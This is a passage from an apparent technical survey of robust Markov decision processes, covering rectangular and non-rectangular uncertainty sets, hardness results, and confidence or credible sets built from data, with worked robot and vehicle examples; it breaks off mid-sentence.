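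*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with $s$-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* covers a broad family of sets in which all actions in a state share one budget $\kappa$:

$$\sum_{a\in A}d_a(p_a,\hat p_a)\le\kappa .$$

Here $d_a$ measures how far the probabilities for action $a$ deviate from their nominal values. Weighted L1 and L2 distances and $\phi$-divergences all fit this form.

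Because the set is convex, the planner can swap the maximum and the minimum. The backup then equals the lowest level $\theta$ to which nature can push the values of all actions at once. To test a level, the planner solves a small projection problem for each action, finding the smallest deviation that brings its value down to $\theta$, and adds up these deviations. If the total is within the budget, nature can reach $\theta$ and the planner tries a lower level. Otherwise, it tries a higher one.

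Suppose action A leads to a state worth 10 with nominal probability 0.8, and action B does so with nominal probability 0.6. Otherwise, both lead to a state worth 0. The shared L1 budget is 0.8. Lowering an action's value by 1 requires moving 0.1 of probability to the state worth 0, which uses 0.2 of the budget.

| Level $\theta$ | Budget for A | Budget for B | Total | Can nature reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
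| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | no |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | yes |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | yes, exactly |

The backup is therefore 5, and an even mix of A and B achieves it. The mix has a nominal value of 7. Spending the whole budget on either action lowers that action's value by 4, but the value of the mix by only 2. If the planner always took A, nature would spend the whole budget on A, and the value would fall to 4.

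The paper solves the projection problems exactly for L1 and L2 distances and approximately for two $\phi$-divergences, including KL. In tests on synthetic and standard problems, its methods ran several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers. Their theoretical running time is often only a logarithmic factor worse than that of ordinary dynamic programming. A 2021 method by Derman and colleagues is about as fast as ordinary planning, but it allows worst-case "probabilities" that are negative or don't sum to one, which can make the policy more cautious than necessary.

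A shared budget limits the total error but does not link the directions of the errors. It therefore cannot represent Grand-Clément's example, in which action 2 becomes better exactly when action 1 becomes worse.

These methods store a separate decision for every state. *Provably Efficient Algorithms for S- and Non-Rectangular Robust MDPs with General Parameterization* (Satheesh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead covers policies defined by a function with adjustable parameters, which suit problems with too many states to list in a table.

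### One model for good, or a new one at each step

So far the adversary has fixed one model at the start. A *changing* adversary may pick a new model from the set at every step. This extra freedom makes no difference when the set is closed, convex and state-rectangular, just as it makes none for state-action rectangular sets.

Without convexity the two adversaries can differ. Take the start-state example again, but suppose $p$ is either exactly 0 or exactly 1. Against a fixed $p$, the planner can choose at random on the first visit, see where the action leads, and reach the good state every time from then on. At $\gamma=0.9$ this guarantees

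$$0.9\left(\frac12+\frac{0.81}{0.19}\right)\approx4.29 .$$

If nature may change $p$ at every visit, the first observation is useless and the best guarantee drops back to 2.37. If $p$ can also take values between 0 and 1, the planner loses the advantage even when $p$ is fixed, because the planner can learn nothing useful at $p=1/2$.

### When separate worst cases cannot occur together

The two adversaries can also differ when one parameter links several states, even if the set is convex. Suppose a process passes through two states in turn. The first pays 10 with probability $p$, and the second pays 10 with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is unknown but lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Without discounting, the expected total is

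$$10p+10(1-p)=10$$

whatever $p$ is. Backups performed state by state use $p=0.2$ in the first state and $p=0.8$ in the second, which gives $2+2=4$. No single $p$ produces that result. Offered a safe alternative worth 7, a planner who relied on the backups would take it and give up 3 in expectation under every model it considers possible. If the process went through the two states ten times, the backups would give 40 instead of 100. Linking the actions within each state would not help, because here the link runs between states.

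If $p$ can change between the two steps, however, the correct worst case is 4. Whether it can change depends on what $p$ represents. For example, a coin's bias stays the same from one toss to the next, but the wind may change. The planner can ignore this distinction when the uncertainty set is convex and rectangular, but not when states are linked.

Linked states also create opportunities to hedge. In a one-step example based on Grand-Clément's notes, the process starts in one of two states with equal probability, and both depend on the same $p$ between 0 and 1. In the first state, the best action pays $1-p$ on average. In the second, a safe action pays 0 and a risky one pays $2p-1$. If the process is sure to start in the second state, the robust choice is the safe action. If it may start in either, always playing safe in the second state guarantees an average of 0, and so does always taking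 the risk. An even mix guarantees

$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1)=\tfrac14$$

for every $p$, because the risky action pays well exactly when the first state pays badly. The best decision in the second state therefore depends on how likely the first one was, and no single policy is best for every starting distribution. Dynamic programming always produces such a policy, so it cannot solve this problem.

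### Why general sets are hard

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that computing an optimal robust policy is strongly NP-hard when the uncertainty set can have any form. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. Even finding the worst model for a given policy is NP-hard.

Grand-Clément gives a short proof of the second result, adapted from Goh and colleagues. The proof uses the classic hard problem of deciding whether $n$ points joined by one-way arrows have a route that visits every point once and returns to the start.

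1. Turn each point into a state with only one action, so that the planner has nothing to decide. Nature chooses the probabilities of moving along the arrows.
2. Pay 1 whenever the process is at the starting point and 0 elsewhere. Nature therefore wants to keep the process away from the start.
3. Require the probabilities out of each state to sum to one, as usual, and also the probabilities into each state.

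The extra requirement links the states and implies that the process comes back to the start after at most $n$ steps on average, so the expected return is at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. Nature can achieve this minimum only if every trip back takes exactly $n$ steps, which requires a full tour. With 10 points and $\gamma=0.9$, the worst return is about 1.54 if there is a tour and higher if there is not. Computing the worst return therefore determines whether a tour exists.

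Without the extra requirement, the problem is easy. Nature could choose the moves from each point separately. If it could reach a loop that avoids the start, it would send the process there and keep the return at 1.

### Which sets dynamic programming can handle

Planning may still be easy with some uncertainty sets that link states, and researchers have proposed several such sets. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, asked which sets work with dynamic programming in general. They required worst-case backups to give the correct robust value of every stationary policy, for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions. Among closed, convex sets, only rectangular sets meet this requirement.

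The proof depends on whether a single model can be the worst case in every state. When the planner evaluates a policy, the backup in each state minimises a linear function of that state's probabilities. The backups are correct only if one model in the set attains all these minima. No model does in the two-state example, because the minimum is at $p=0.2$ in the first state and at $p=0.8$ in the second.

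For any choice of one corner from each state's set of possible probabilities, some rewards make these corners, or points arbitrarily close to them, the only worst cases. Dynamic programming then works only if the set of allowed models contains the model that combines them. This holds for every combination of corners, and convexity adds all the models in between, so the set of models must be a full product over states.

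Grand-Clément and colleagues also study a weaker requirement, under which the backups need to be correct only when rewards do not depend on the next state. Several non-rectangular sets meet this requirement, but every stationary policy has the same robust value on such a set as on the smallest state-rectangular set containing it. The planner is therefore exactly as cautious as if it had ignored the links between states, even though the original set may describe the uncertainty more accurately. If the set is convex, fixed and changing adversaries again give the same value. In their 2025 slides, *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, the three researchers call non-rectangularity "useless" in this case.

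Despite the theorem, a planner can still approximate, exploit the structure of a particular set, enlarge the state space, or keep a single shared parameter and search over action sequences.

### Factor models

Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, link states through a small number of common factors. Their motivating case is a patient whose health changes over time. Genetics and the nature of the disease affect every stage, so an error in one transition probability should go with errors in the others. Each row of probabilities is a weighted average of $m$ factors:

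$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}u_i(s,a)\,w_i(s').$$

The weights $u_i(s,a)$ are known, and each factor $w_i$ is an uncertain distribution over next states. Any uncertainty set can be written this way with one factor per state and action, so this form alone does not make the problem easier. Goyal and Grand-Clément therefore also assume that each factor can take any value in its own set $\mathcal W_i$, regardless of the other factors, which they call r-rectangularity.

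If the reward is $r(s,a)$, whatever the next state, the worst value of an action is

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{m}u_i(s,a)\ \min_{w\in\mathcal W_i}\sum_{s'}w(s')\,v(s').$$

The minimum for each factor is the same in every state and for every action, so the planner computes it once per sweep. With 100 states, 10 actions and 5 factors, a sweep needs 5 minimisations instead of 1,000. At least one optimal policy takes a fixed action in each state, so the planner does not need to randomise.

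The formula also explains why the links between states do not reduce caution. Suppose two stretches of road share an uncertain ice factor. The version of the factor that is worst for one stretch is also worst for the other, so requiring the same version for both does not make the worst case any milder. The two-state example is different because a low $p$ is worst for one state and a high $p$ is worst for the other. One can write this example with a single factor, a coin of unknown bias tossed in both states, if the reward is for heads in the first state and for tails in the second. But the rewards then depend on the next state, so the formula no longer applies, and backups return 4 instead of 10.

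In tests on two problems, Goyal and Grand-Clément found that the factor model's policy had a better worst case and a better nominal return than the policy from a state-rectangular set, and they concluded that factor models are less conservative. But by the later theorem, a factor set and the smallest rectangular set containing it give the same robust values when rewards are of the kind they assume, so the rectangular set in the tests must have been a different one. The advantage came from the size and shape of the sets, and a rectangular set built from the same factors would have matched it.

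### Limiting how many states deviate

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2016) instead limit how many times the probabilities can deviate from the nominal model over a finite number of steps, because a few estimates may be badly wrong, but the estimates are probably not all wrong in the worst direction at once.

In the two-state example, let the nominal value of $p$ be 0.5, so that each state has an expected reward of 5. If only one state may deviate, the worst total is $5+2=7$, compared with 4 when both may deviate. The effect grows with the number of steps. In the earlier 20-step task, the chance of finishing falls from 0.67 to 0.36 if every step can deviate. If at most three steps can deviate, it falls only to $0.98^{17}\times0.95^3$, or about 0.61.

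Such a set is not rectangular, since a deviation in one state uses up part of what remains for the others. The planner can still use dynamic programming by adding the number of remaining deviations, $k$, to the state. For each action it then compares two values:

- the nominal average of the next values, with $k$ deviations still available;
- the worst allowed average of the next values, with $k-1$ still available.

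The action's value is the lower of the two, and the planner chooses the action with the highest value. When $k$ reaches zero, only the nominal average remains. Tracking $k$ from 0 to $K$ multiplies the number of states by $K+1$. This method lets the action depend on $k$, so it assumes the planner can tell when a deviation has occurred. A planner that sees only which states the process visits often cannot tell, and may then be unable to achieve the computed value.

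Limiting the total size of the errors in all states, instead of their number, also links the states. *Non-Rectangular Robust MDPs with Normed Uncertainty Sets* (2025) shows that the general hardness result does not apply to these sets when the total is measured by an $L_p$ norm, a family that includes the L1 and L2 distances. Fixing how much of the total goes to each state and action gives an ordinary state-action rectangular set. The full set is the union of infinitely many such sets, one for each way of dividing the total. The paper uses this structure to compute the robust value of a given policy in polynomial time.

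## Building the uncertainty set from data

A robust value is guaranteed only if the uncertainty set contains the true model, so the set must not be too small. If it is too large, the planner gives up return to guard against errors that the data already rule out. The usual compromise is a *confidence region*, a set that contains the true model with a stated probability, such as 95%. That probability describes the procedure for building the set. If many planners each gathered their own data and followed this procedure, at least 95% of their sets would contain the true model.

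### Intervals from counts

Suppose the planner has recorded $n$ independent transitions from one state under one action, and $k$ of them led to a particular successor. The estimated probability is $\hat p=k/n$, and the true probability $p$ may be higher. Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap. Let $X$ be 1 if a transition leads to that successor and 0 otherwise. A non-negative quantity exceeds $c$ times its mean with probability at most $1/c$, so for any $\lambda>0$

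$$\Pr(p-\hat p\ge t)\ \le\ e^{-\lambda nt}\Bigl(\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda(p-X)}\Bigr)^{n}.$$

As a function of $\lambda$, the logarithm of this expectation starts at zero with zero slope. Its second derivative is the variance of a variable that takes only the values 0 and 1, which is never more than 1/4. The logarithm is therefore at most $\lambda^2/8$, and choosing $\lambda=4t$ gives

$$\Pr(p-\hat p\ge t)\le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

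Setting the right-hand side equal to an error rate $\delta$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$p\le\hat p+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

An interval that limits $p$ on both sides has $2/\delta$ in place of $1/\delta$.

The binomial distribution gives a tighter limit because it uses the actual chance of each count. The upper bound is the value $u$ at which $k$ or fewer occurrences would have probability exactly $\delta$:

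$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom ni u^i(1-u)^{n-i}=\delta .$$

This bound falls below the true $p$ only when the probability of getting the observed count or a lower one is less than $\delta$, so the bound fails with probability at most $\delta$. The two-sided version, with $\delta/2$ at each end, is called the exact interval or the Clopper–Pearson interval.

The robot from the route example needs only an upper bound on its crash probability. It takes the fast route if that bound is below 1/15, because the slow route is worth 6 for certain. The one-sided 95% bounds are:

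| Record | Hoeffding bound | Robust value of fast route | Exact bound | Robust value of fast route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 crashes in 50 trips | 0.21 | −2.8 | 0.12 | 2.8 |
| 20 crashes in 500 trips | 0.095 | 4.3 | 0.058 | 6.5 |

After 50 trips, the robot takes the slow route under either bound. After 500 trips with the same crash rate, it can take the fast route only under the exact bound. Under Hoeffding's bound, it would need about 2,100 trips at that rate before it could take the fast route.

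Hoeffding's bound is loose here because it allows for a variance of 1/4, the value at $p=1/2$, while the variance at $p=0.04$ is only 0.038. The difference matters most for rare events, which are usually what a planner has to estimate to avoid accidents. If the robot never crashes, Hoeffding's upper bound on the crash probability takes 338 trips to fall below 1/15, while the exact bound takes 44.

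Using the exact bound at 95% confidence makes the robot less likely to take the fast route, even when that route is better. If the true crash probability is 0.08, an ordinary planner wrongly chooses the fast route after about 43% of 50-trip records. A planner using the exact bound does so only if the record contains no crashes, which happens 1.5% of the time. If the true probability is 0.04, the fast route is better, but the robot takes it only 13% of the time because it still needs a crash-free record.

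### Many outcomes and many actions

An action with many successors needs a limit on the whole distribution. The L1 distance between the estimate and the truth is twice the largest difference in the probability they give to any group of successors:

$$\|\hat p-p\|_1=2\max_{B}\,\bigl[\hat p(B)-p(B)\bigr].$$

Hoeffding's inequality applies to each group $B$, since a transition either lands in the group or does not. The L1 distance reaches $d$ only if some group is off by at least $d/2$, which has probability at most $e^{-nd^2/2}$ for any one group. With $b$ successors there are $2^b-2$ groups to check, leaving out the empty group and the full one. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, a fact known as the *union bound*. Adding up the groups gives the L1 bound of Weissman and co-authors:

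$$\Pr\bigl(\|\hat p-p\|_1\ge d\bigr)\le(2^b-2)\,e^{-nd^2/2}.$$

A plan relies on the estimates for many states and actions at once. If the planner builds 100 separate regions at 95% confidence and their errors are independent, all 100 are correct with probability $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. The union bound solves this too. With $m$ state-action pairs, the planner gives each an error rate of $\delta/m$, and the chance of any failure is then at most $\delta$, whether or not the errors are independent. The L1 radius becomes

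$$d=\sqrt{\frac2n\,\ln\frac{m\,(2^b-2)}{\delta}}.$$

With 10 successors, 100 state-action pairs, 200 samples per pair and 95% confidence overall, the radius is about 0.38. With 20,000 samples per pair, it is about 0.04. If $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards are between 0 and 1, policy values lie between 0 and 10. By the limit from the dynamic programming calculation, a radius of 0.04 can then lower a policy's value by up to about 2. For a radius of 0.38 the limit is 19, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the full range of values.

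The number of state-action pairs adds little to the radius because it enters through a logarithm. With a single pair, the radius after 200 samples would be 0.32 instead of 0.38. Exact intervals for rare events are more sensitive to the number of pairs. If the robot's route were one of 100 uncertain actions, its bound after 2 crashes in 50 trips would rise from 0.12 to 0.22. In either case the planner must divide the error rate, because dividing the interval's width would make the intervals narrower as the number of unknown probabilities grew.

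An alternative to the L1 ball is a separate interval for each transition probability, but intervals are better suited to actions with few successors. The problem above has 1,000 transitions, and Hoeffding's inequality gives each an interval of ±0.16. If all ten successors of an action have an estimated probability of 0.1, nature can reduce six of them to zero and move 0.6 of the probability to the other four. The L1 ball allows it to move only 0.19.

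The number of successors is a bigger problem, because the radius grows with the square root of the number of states if every state can follow every other. To keep the radius constant, the number of samples of each pair must grow in proportion to the number of states, and Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, conclude that the whole data set must grow roughly with the square of that number. They also derive a smaller radius for problems in which the planner knows how the successors rank by value. Only $b$ groups matter in that case, each consisting of the best few successors, so $b$ replaces $2^b$ in the formula for the radius. For 100 successors, 100 pairs and 200 samples of each pair, this reduces the radius from 0.88 to 0.35. Planners seldom know the ranking beforehand, but the reduction shows how much of the radius comes from guarding against every possible ranking.

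### Bayesian credible sets

A Bayesian planner can instead use the data to update a prior distribution over models and then choose a *credible set*, which contains, for example, 95% of the updated probability. Given the prior and the observed data, the true model has a 95% probability of being in this set. A 95% confidence region comes from a method that would capture the true model in 95% of the data sets that model could generate.

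A convenient prior for transition counts is the Dirichlet distribution, which acts like a set of imaginary earlier observations. The planner updates it by adding the real counts to the imaginary ones. Petrik and Russell build an L1 ball around the mean of the updated distribution. They sample many possible transition vectors for a state and action, compute each one's distance from the mean, and choose the smallest radius that leaves out at most a fraction $\delta/m$ of them.

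The drawback of this method is that the radius depends on very few draws. Petrik and Russell used 1,000 draws for each state-action pair. In one of their test problems, with 20 states, 2 actions and 90% confidence, at most two of the 1,000 draws could lie outside the ball. A problem with thousands of pairs would need far more draws because the tail to estimate would be even smaller.

With little prior information, the Bayesian result for the robot is almost the same as the exact bound. If every crash probability was equally plausible beforehand, 2 crashes in 50 trips give a 95% upper limit of 0.118, compared with the exact bound's 0.121. If the planner's prior is instead equivalent to 100 earlier trips with 3 crashes, perhaps because similar robots have used the road, the limit drops to 0.060 and the robot takes the fast route. This prior is misleading if the other robots had better brakes,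 and the calculation does not correct for that.

### Guarantees without a confidence region

A set can guarantee a return even if it almost certainly excludes the true model. In the example with equally plausible crash probabilities, an uncertainty set containing only the value 0.118 almost certainly excludes the true crash probability. But there is a 95% chance that the true crash probability is below 0.118, and therefore that the fast route's true value is above its robust value, $10-60\times0.118=2.9$.

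Petrik and Russell extend this idea to whole plans. Let $\hat v$ be the robust value function of the chosen policy, and let $p^*$ be the true next-state probabilities for a state and the policy's action there. To guarantee the return, the set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ only has to satisfy

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\hat v(s')\ \le\ \sum_{s'}p^*(s')\,\hat v(s')$$

in every state. If it does, one backup of $\hat v$ under the true probabilities gives values at least as high as $\hat v$. Repeating the true backup can only raise them further, and in the limit they reach the policy's true value. So $\hat v$ never exceeds the true value.

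A confidence region ensures much more than this, because it makes the inequality hold for every policy and every value function at once. With one uncertain number, such as the robot's crash probability, the extra protection doesn't make the plan more conservative, but with many successors it makes the plan much more conservative. Suppose five successors are worth 1 to 5, and each occurred 40 times in 200 observations. The average value is 3. The 95% L1 ball has radius 0.25 and allows the average to fall to 2.49. If the planner instead computes the posterior distribution of the average directly, starting from a uniform prior, the 5% point is about 2.84. A set that contains any one distribution with an average of 2.84 is enough for this value function.

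The difficulty is that the planner must know $\hat v$ to build the set, and must have the set to compute $\hat v$. Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF, alternates between the two:

1. Start with a guess for the value function.
2. For each state and action, find the smallest L1 ball that gives a safe average for every value function collected so far.
3. Solve the robust problem with these balls.
4. If the balls are also safe for the resulting value function, stop. Otherwise add that function to the collection and return to step 2.

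This loop may never stop, so after a fixed number of rounds the planner can use ordinary credible sets for the states and actions that still fail the check.

The argument depends on the Bayesian view, which treats the data as fixed, so $\hat v$ is also fixed and only $p^*$ is uncertain. A frequentist guarantee has to hold over repeated data sets, and $\hat v$ changes with each one. Errors in the data then affect both the estimated probabilities and the value function. The same selection effect makes an ordinary planner's chosen policy look better than it is. A confidence region avoids this problem because its guarantee holds for all value functions at once.

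Petrik and Russell tested the methods on a single backup with five successors, using 200 simulated data sets and a target of 95% confidence. The guaranteed value never exceeded the true value with either the L1 confidence region or the credible set, so both were more cautious than intended. With RSVF, it exceeded the true value about 5% of the time, which matches the target. This test favours the Bayesian methods because the researchers drew the true probabilities from the same prior that the planner used. In two complete planning problems, RSVF gave tighter bounds than the other robust methods, but no method's guaranteed value ever exceeded the true value, so even RSVF was too cautious. One likely reason is the union bound, which assumes the worst case, where the chances of error in every state and action add up.

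### Updating intervals as data arrive

The bounds above hold for a sample size fixed in advance, so they need adjusting if the planner updates its set as it collects data. If the robot recomputes its exact bound after every trip and takes the fast route as soon as the bound permits, every check is another chance for error, and the overall error rate can exceed 5%. One remedy is to allow an error rate of $\delta/(j(j+1))$ at the $j$-th check, since these rates add up to at most $\delta$ over any number of checks. Checking only when the number of trips has doubled keeps $j$ small.

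Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, take a different approach. Each transition has a probability interval $[\underline p,\overline p]$ and two strengths, $\underline n\le\overline n$, which state how many observations the interval is worth. When $N$ new observations of the state and action arrive, $k$ of which follow this transition, the planner computes

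$$\underline p'=\frac{n\,\underline p+k}{n+N},\qquad \overline p'=\frac{n\,\overline p+k}{n+N},$$

and adds $N$ to both strengths. If the new data agree with the old intervals, $n$ is the larger strength $\overline n$. If they conflict, $n$ is the smaller strength $\underline n$, so the new data count for more. For the lower limits, a conflict means that some successor's observed frequency is below its interval. For the upper limits, it means that some frequency is above its interval.

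Suilen and colleagues start with intervals from 0.0001 to 0.9999 and strengths of 5 and 10. The robot's interval for the crash probability is then 0.033 to 0.20 after 2 crashes in 50 trips, and 0.039 to 0.059 after 20 crashes in 500 trips. New data can move an interval outside its old limits, and can widen it when there are three or more successors, so an early run of bad luck does not permanently exclude the true value.

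These intervals converge to the true probabilities if the system does not change, but they are not confidence regions. Their width shrinks as $1/n$, while the sampling error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, so with enough data the intervals become narrower than the error they should cover. Suppose the true crash probability is 0.04 and 5,000 trips arrive as one batch. The updated upper limit then falls below 0.04 about 25% of the time. The estimate will be quite accurate by then, but the robust value is not a 95% guarantee.

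The method's main advantage is that it can handle change. Suppose ice forms on the fast route after 500 trips, and the robot crashes 12 times in the next 50. Because the old data outweigh the new, the interval moves only to 0.057–0.075, far below the recent crash rate of 0.24. Suilen and colleagues therefore cap the strengths. With caps of 20 and 30, the interval moves to 0.183–0.188, which is much closer to the recent rate but misleadingly narrow, since the estimate now depends mostly on 50 trips.

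In six test problems, each repeated 100 times, the planner using these intervals found an optimal policy sooner than planners using Hoeffding intervals, single-number estimates, or the wider sets of the reinforcement learning algorithm UCRL2. Single-number estimates were the most likely to overestimate how well the policy would perform. In a betting game with a 20% chance of winning each bet, they led to bad policies that took almost 10,000 runs to correct. The robust planners did well from the start, but partly because they defaulted to not betting, which happened to be optimal.

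To test adaptation, Suilen and colleagues swapped the transition probabilities partway through a 30-state problem, so that the opposite action became best. Only their method found the optimal policy both before and after the change, and it adapted faster with lower caps. They left Hoeffding intervals out of this comparison because their guarantee is meaningless once the probabilities change.

### When the unknowns are coefficients

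Counting works only if the same states recur. The position and speed of a vehicle vary continuously, so a planner may never see exactly the same state twice. It can still learn from the data if a few unknown coefficients govern the motion everywhere. Leurent, Efimov and Maillard (2020), in *Robust-Adaptive Control of Linear Systems*, consider systems of the form

$$\dot x=A(\theta)\,x+Bu+D\omega,\qquad A(\theta)=A+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\theta_i\phi_i .$$

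Here $x$ is the state, $\dot x$ its rate of change, $u$ the control and $\omega$ a disturbance. The planner knows every matrix and must estimate only the $d$ coefficients in $\theta$. Moving the known terms to one side turns each noisy measurement of $\dot x$ into a linear equation, $y_n=\Phi_n\theta+\eta_n$, where $\Phi_n$ is the matrix with columns $\phi_1x_n,\dots,\phi_dx_n$ and $\eta_n$ is the combined noise.

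The simplest case is a vehicle with speed $v$ and an unknown friction coefficient $\theta$, so that $\dot v=-\theta v+u$ apart from noise. Subtracting the measured acceleration from $u$ gives $y_n=\theta v_n+\eta_n$. Regularised least squares chooses the $\theta$ that minimises

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{(y_n-\theta v_n)^2}{\sigma^2}+\lambda\theta^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level and the small penalty $\lambda$ keeps the estimate stable when there are few data. The solution is

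$$\hat\theta=\frac1G\sum_{n=1}^N\frac{v_ny_n}{\sigma^2},\qquad G=\lambda+\sum_{n=1}^N\frac{v_n^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

$G$ measures the information in the data. Fast motion adds much more information than slow motion, and data from a stationary vehicle contain no information about friction.

To bound the error, write $Z=\sum_n v_n\eta_n/\sigma^2$ for the accumulated noise. Substituting for $y_n$ gives $\hat\theta-\theta=(Z-\lambda\theta)/G$, and therefore

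$$\sqrt G\,|\hat\theta-\theta|\ \le\ \frac{|Z|}{\sqrt G}+\frac{\lambda|\theta|}{\sqrt G}.$$

If the planner knows that $|\theta|\le S$, the last term is at most $\sqrt\lambda\,S$, because $G\ge\lambda$. The noise term needs a probability argument, which Leurent and colleagues adapt from Abbasi-Yadkori and co-authors. Assume that the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For any fixed number $z$, the quantity $\exp\bigl(zZ-\tfrac12z^2(G-\lambda)\bigr)$ starts at 1, and its expected value never rises as data arrive. Averaging it over $z$, with a normal weight of variance $1/\lambda$, gives

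$$\sqrt{\frac\lambda G}\;\exp\Bigl(\frac{Z^2}{2G}\Bigr).$$

The expected value of this average never rises either, so the probability that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. Solving for $Z$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every $N$,

$$|\hat\theta-\theta|\le\frac{\beta}{\sqrt G},\qquad \beta=\sqrt{2\ln\frac{\sqrt{G}}{\delta\sqrt{\lambda}}}+\sqrt\lambda\,S .$$

Because the bound holds at all times together, the planner may check it as often as it likes without increasing the error rate.

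With 100 measurements at speed 1, $\sigma=0.1$, $\lambda=1$, $S=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, we get $G=10{,}001$ and $\beta=4.90$, so the estimate is accurate to within 0.049. If the estimate is 0.30, the friction coefficient is between about 0.25 and 0.35. An ordinary 95% interval, valid for only a single sample size, would be ±0.020, so the added protection makes the interval about 2.5 times as wide. At speed 0.1, 100 measurements would give $G=101$ and an interval of ±0.42.

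### From an ellipsoid to a box

With several coefficients, $G$ becomes a matrix. Let $\Sigma$ be the matrix that plays the part of $\sigma^2$, and let $S$ be a limit on the size of each coefficient. The estimate and its confidence region are

$$\hat\theta=G^{-1}\sum_{n=1}^N\Phi_n^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}y_n,\qquad G=\lambda I+\sum_{n=1}^N\Phi_n^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}\Phi_n,$$

$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^{\mathsf T}G\,(\theta-\hat\theta)\le\beta^2,\qquad \beta=\sqrt{2\ln\frac{\sqrt{\det G}}{\delta\,\lambda^{d/2}}}+\sqrt{\lambda d}\,S .$$

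The last term belongs outside the square root, as Leurent and colleagues' proof shows. The region is an ellipsoid centred on $\hat\theta$. Its semi-axis along each eigenvector of $G$ has length $\beta$ divided by the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue. The ellipsoid is therefore longest in the direction where the data are least informative.

Planning is easier with a box, because a box has finitely many corners. If $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $G$, every point in the ellipsoid satisfies

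$$\lambda_{\min}\,\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2\le(\theta-\hat\theta)^{\mathsf T}G\,(\theta-\hat\theta)\le\beta^2,$$

so no coefficient is off by more than $\beta/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$, the longest semi-axis. A box with this half-width in every direction contains the whole ellipsoid. The largest eigenvalue would give the shortest semi-axis instead, and a box of that size would cut off part of the region.

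This box can be much larger than necessary. Suppose friction differs between the forward and sideways directions, and the vehicle moved at speed 1 forwards but only 0.1 sideways. With 100 measurements and the same settings as before, the semi-axes are 0.059 and 0.58. The simple box allows an error of 0.58 in both coefficients, about ten times more than necessary for the forward one. Leurent and colleagues also give a tighter construction that aligns the box with the axes of the ellipsoid, so each side has its own length. Either box has $2^d$ corners, which the planner can use to compute bounds on future states. They list $\delta=0.9$ for their simulations, which by their definition guarantees only 10% coverage. They may have meant a confidence level of 0.9.

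The ellipsoid requires noise that averages out. Leurent, Efimov and Maillard (2020), in *Robust-Adaptive Interval Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems*, assume only that the noise stays within known limits. Such noise may shift every measurement in the same direction, so their error bound does not shrink as data accumulate. The bound also requires the state to vary enough, in every time window of a given length, to reveal all the coefficients. Since the bound holds with certainty, the planner can keep only the coefficients that lie in every region computed so far. The resulting set never grows, so a coefficient that changes later may fall outside it permanently.

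### What breaks the guarantee

The bounds for counts assume independent observations. Under the Markov property, the outcomes of separate visits to the same state and action are independent, but only if the state includes everything that affects the outcome. Suppose the robot makes ten trips a day, and trips on the same day share the same weather. If the outcomes of two such trips have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the observed crash rate is 2.8 times what it would be with independent trips. The 500 trips then contain about as much information as 180 independent ones. At the same crash rate, the exact bound rises from 0.058 to about 0.072, so the robot should take the slow route instead.

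Drift is harder to deal with because more data do not help. Data from last summer's trips can give a narrow interval that may no longer be accurate if the road has changed since. Discarding old data or capping their weight lets the estimate follow the change, but only after the planner has seen some of its effects.

A set may also leave out an outcome that never occurred in the records. If the planner lists the outcome as possible, the exact bound still allows it a probability of up to 0.058 after 50 trips without an occurrence. Some methods give up this protection to reduce caution. In their tests, Petrik and Russell treated unseen transitions as impossible when they built the L1 confidence regions, and Suilen and colleagues assume that the planner knows in advance which transitions can occur. No method based on transition probabilities protects against a state that is missing from the model.

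The confidence ellipsoid is reliable only if the model's equations are right. Suppose resistance is $0.3v^2$, where $v$ is speed, but the planner assumes it is proportional to $v$. At speed 1, $0.3v^2$ equals $0.3v$, and the planner estimates a friction coefficient of 0.30 ± 0.049. At speed 2, the actual resistance is twice what the linear model predicts. More data at speed 1 would narrow the interval but leave this error unchanged.

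### Rejecting a model structure

New measurements can expose this kind of mistake. Leurent and colleagues use the current region to compute the set of measurements that a structure allows at the next step. They apply the box of possible coefficients to the current state and control, then widen the result by the limits on the noise. If the next measurement lies outside this set, they reject the structure. This check is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time.

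In the friction example, the linear structure allows a resistance between 0.50 and 0.70 at speed 2. If the noise is at most 0.3 in either direction, the measurement should lie between 0.20 and 1.00. The actual resistance is 1.2, so a single typical measurement is enough to reject the linear structure. At speed 1, the test would never have found the error. Unless earlier data covered similar speeds, the test can detect the error only after the vehicle reaches a speed at which its model is dangerously wrong.

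Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so a limit set at three standard deviations excludes about one measurement in 370. Once the box is narrow, the planner will therefore eventually reject even the correct structure in a long run. If the noise always stays within the limits, the planner rejects the correct structure with probability at most $\delta$ over the whole run. This holds for any number of candidates, because the guarantee requires only the correct structure's region to be valid. If the correct structure is not among the candidates, the planner may keep a wrong one or reject them all.

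Leurent and colleagues use the test for a car approaching an intersection. The equations for another vehicle's motion depend on the route its driver intends to take, so each possible route gives a different structure. The planner keeps every structure that fits the observations so far and chooses the sequence of actions with the best worst case among them:

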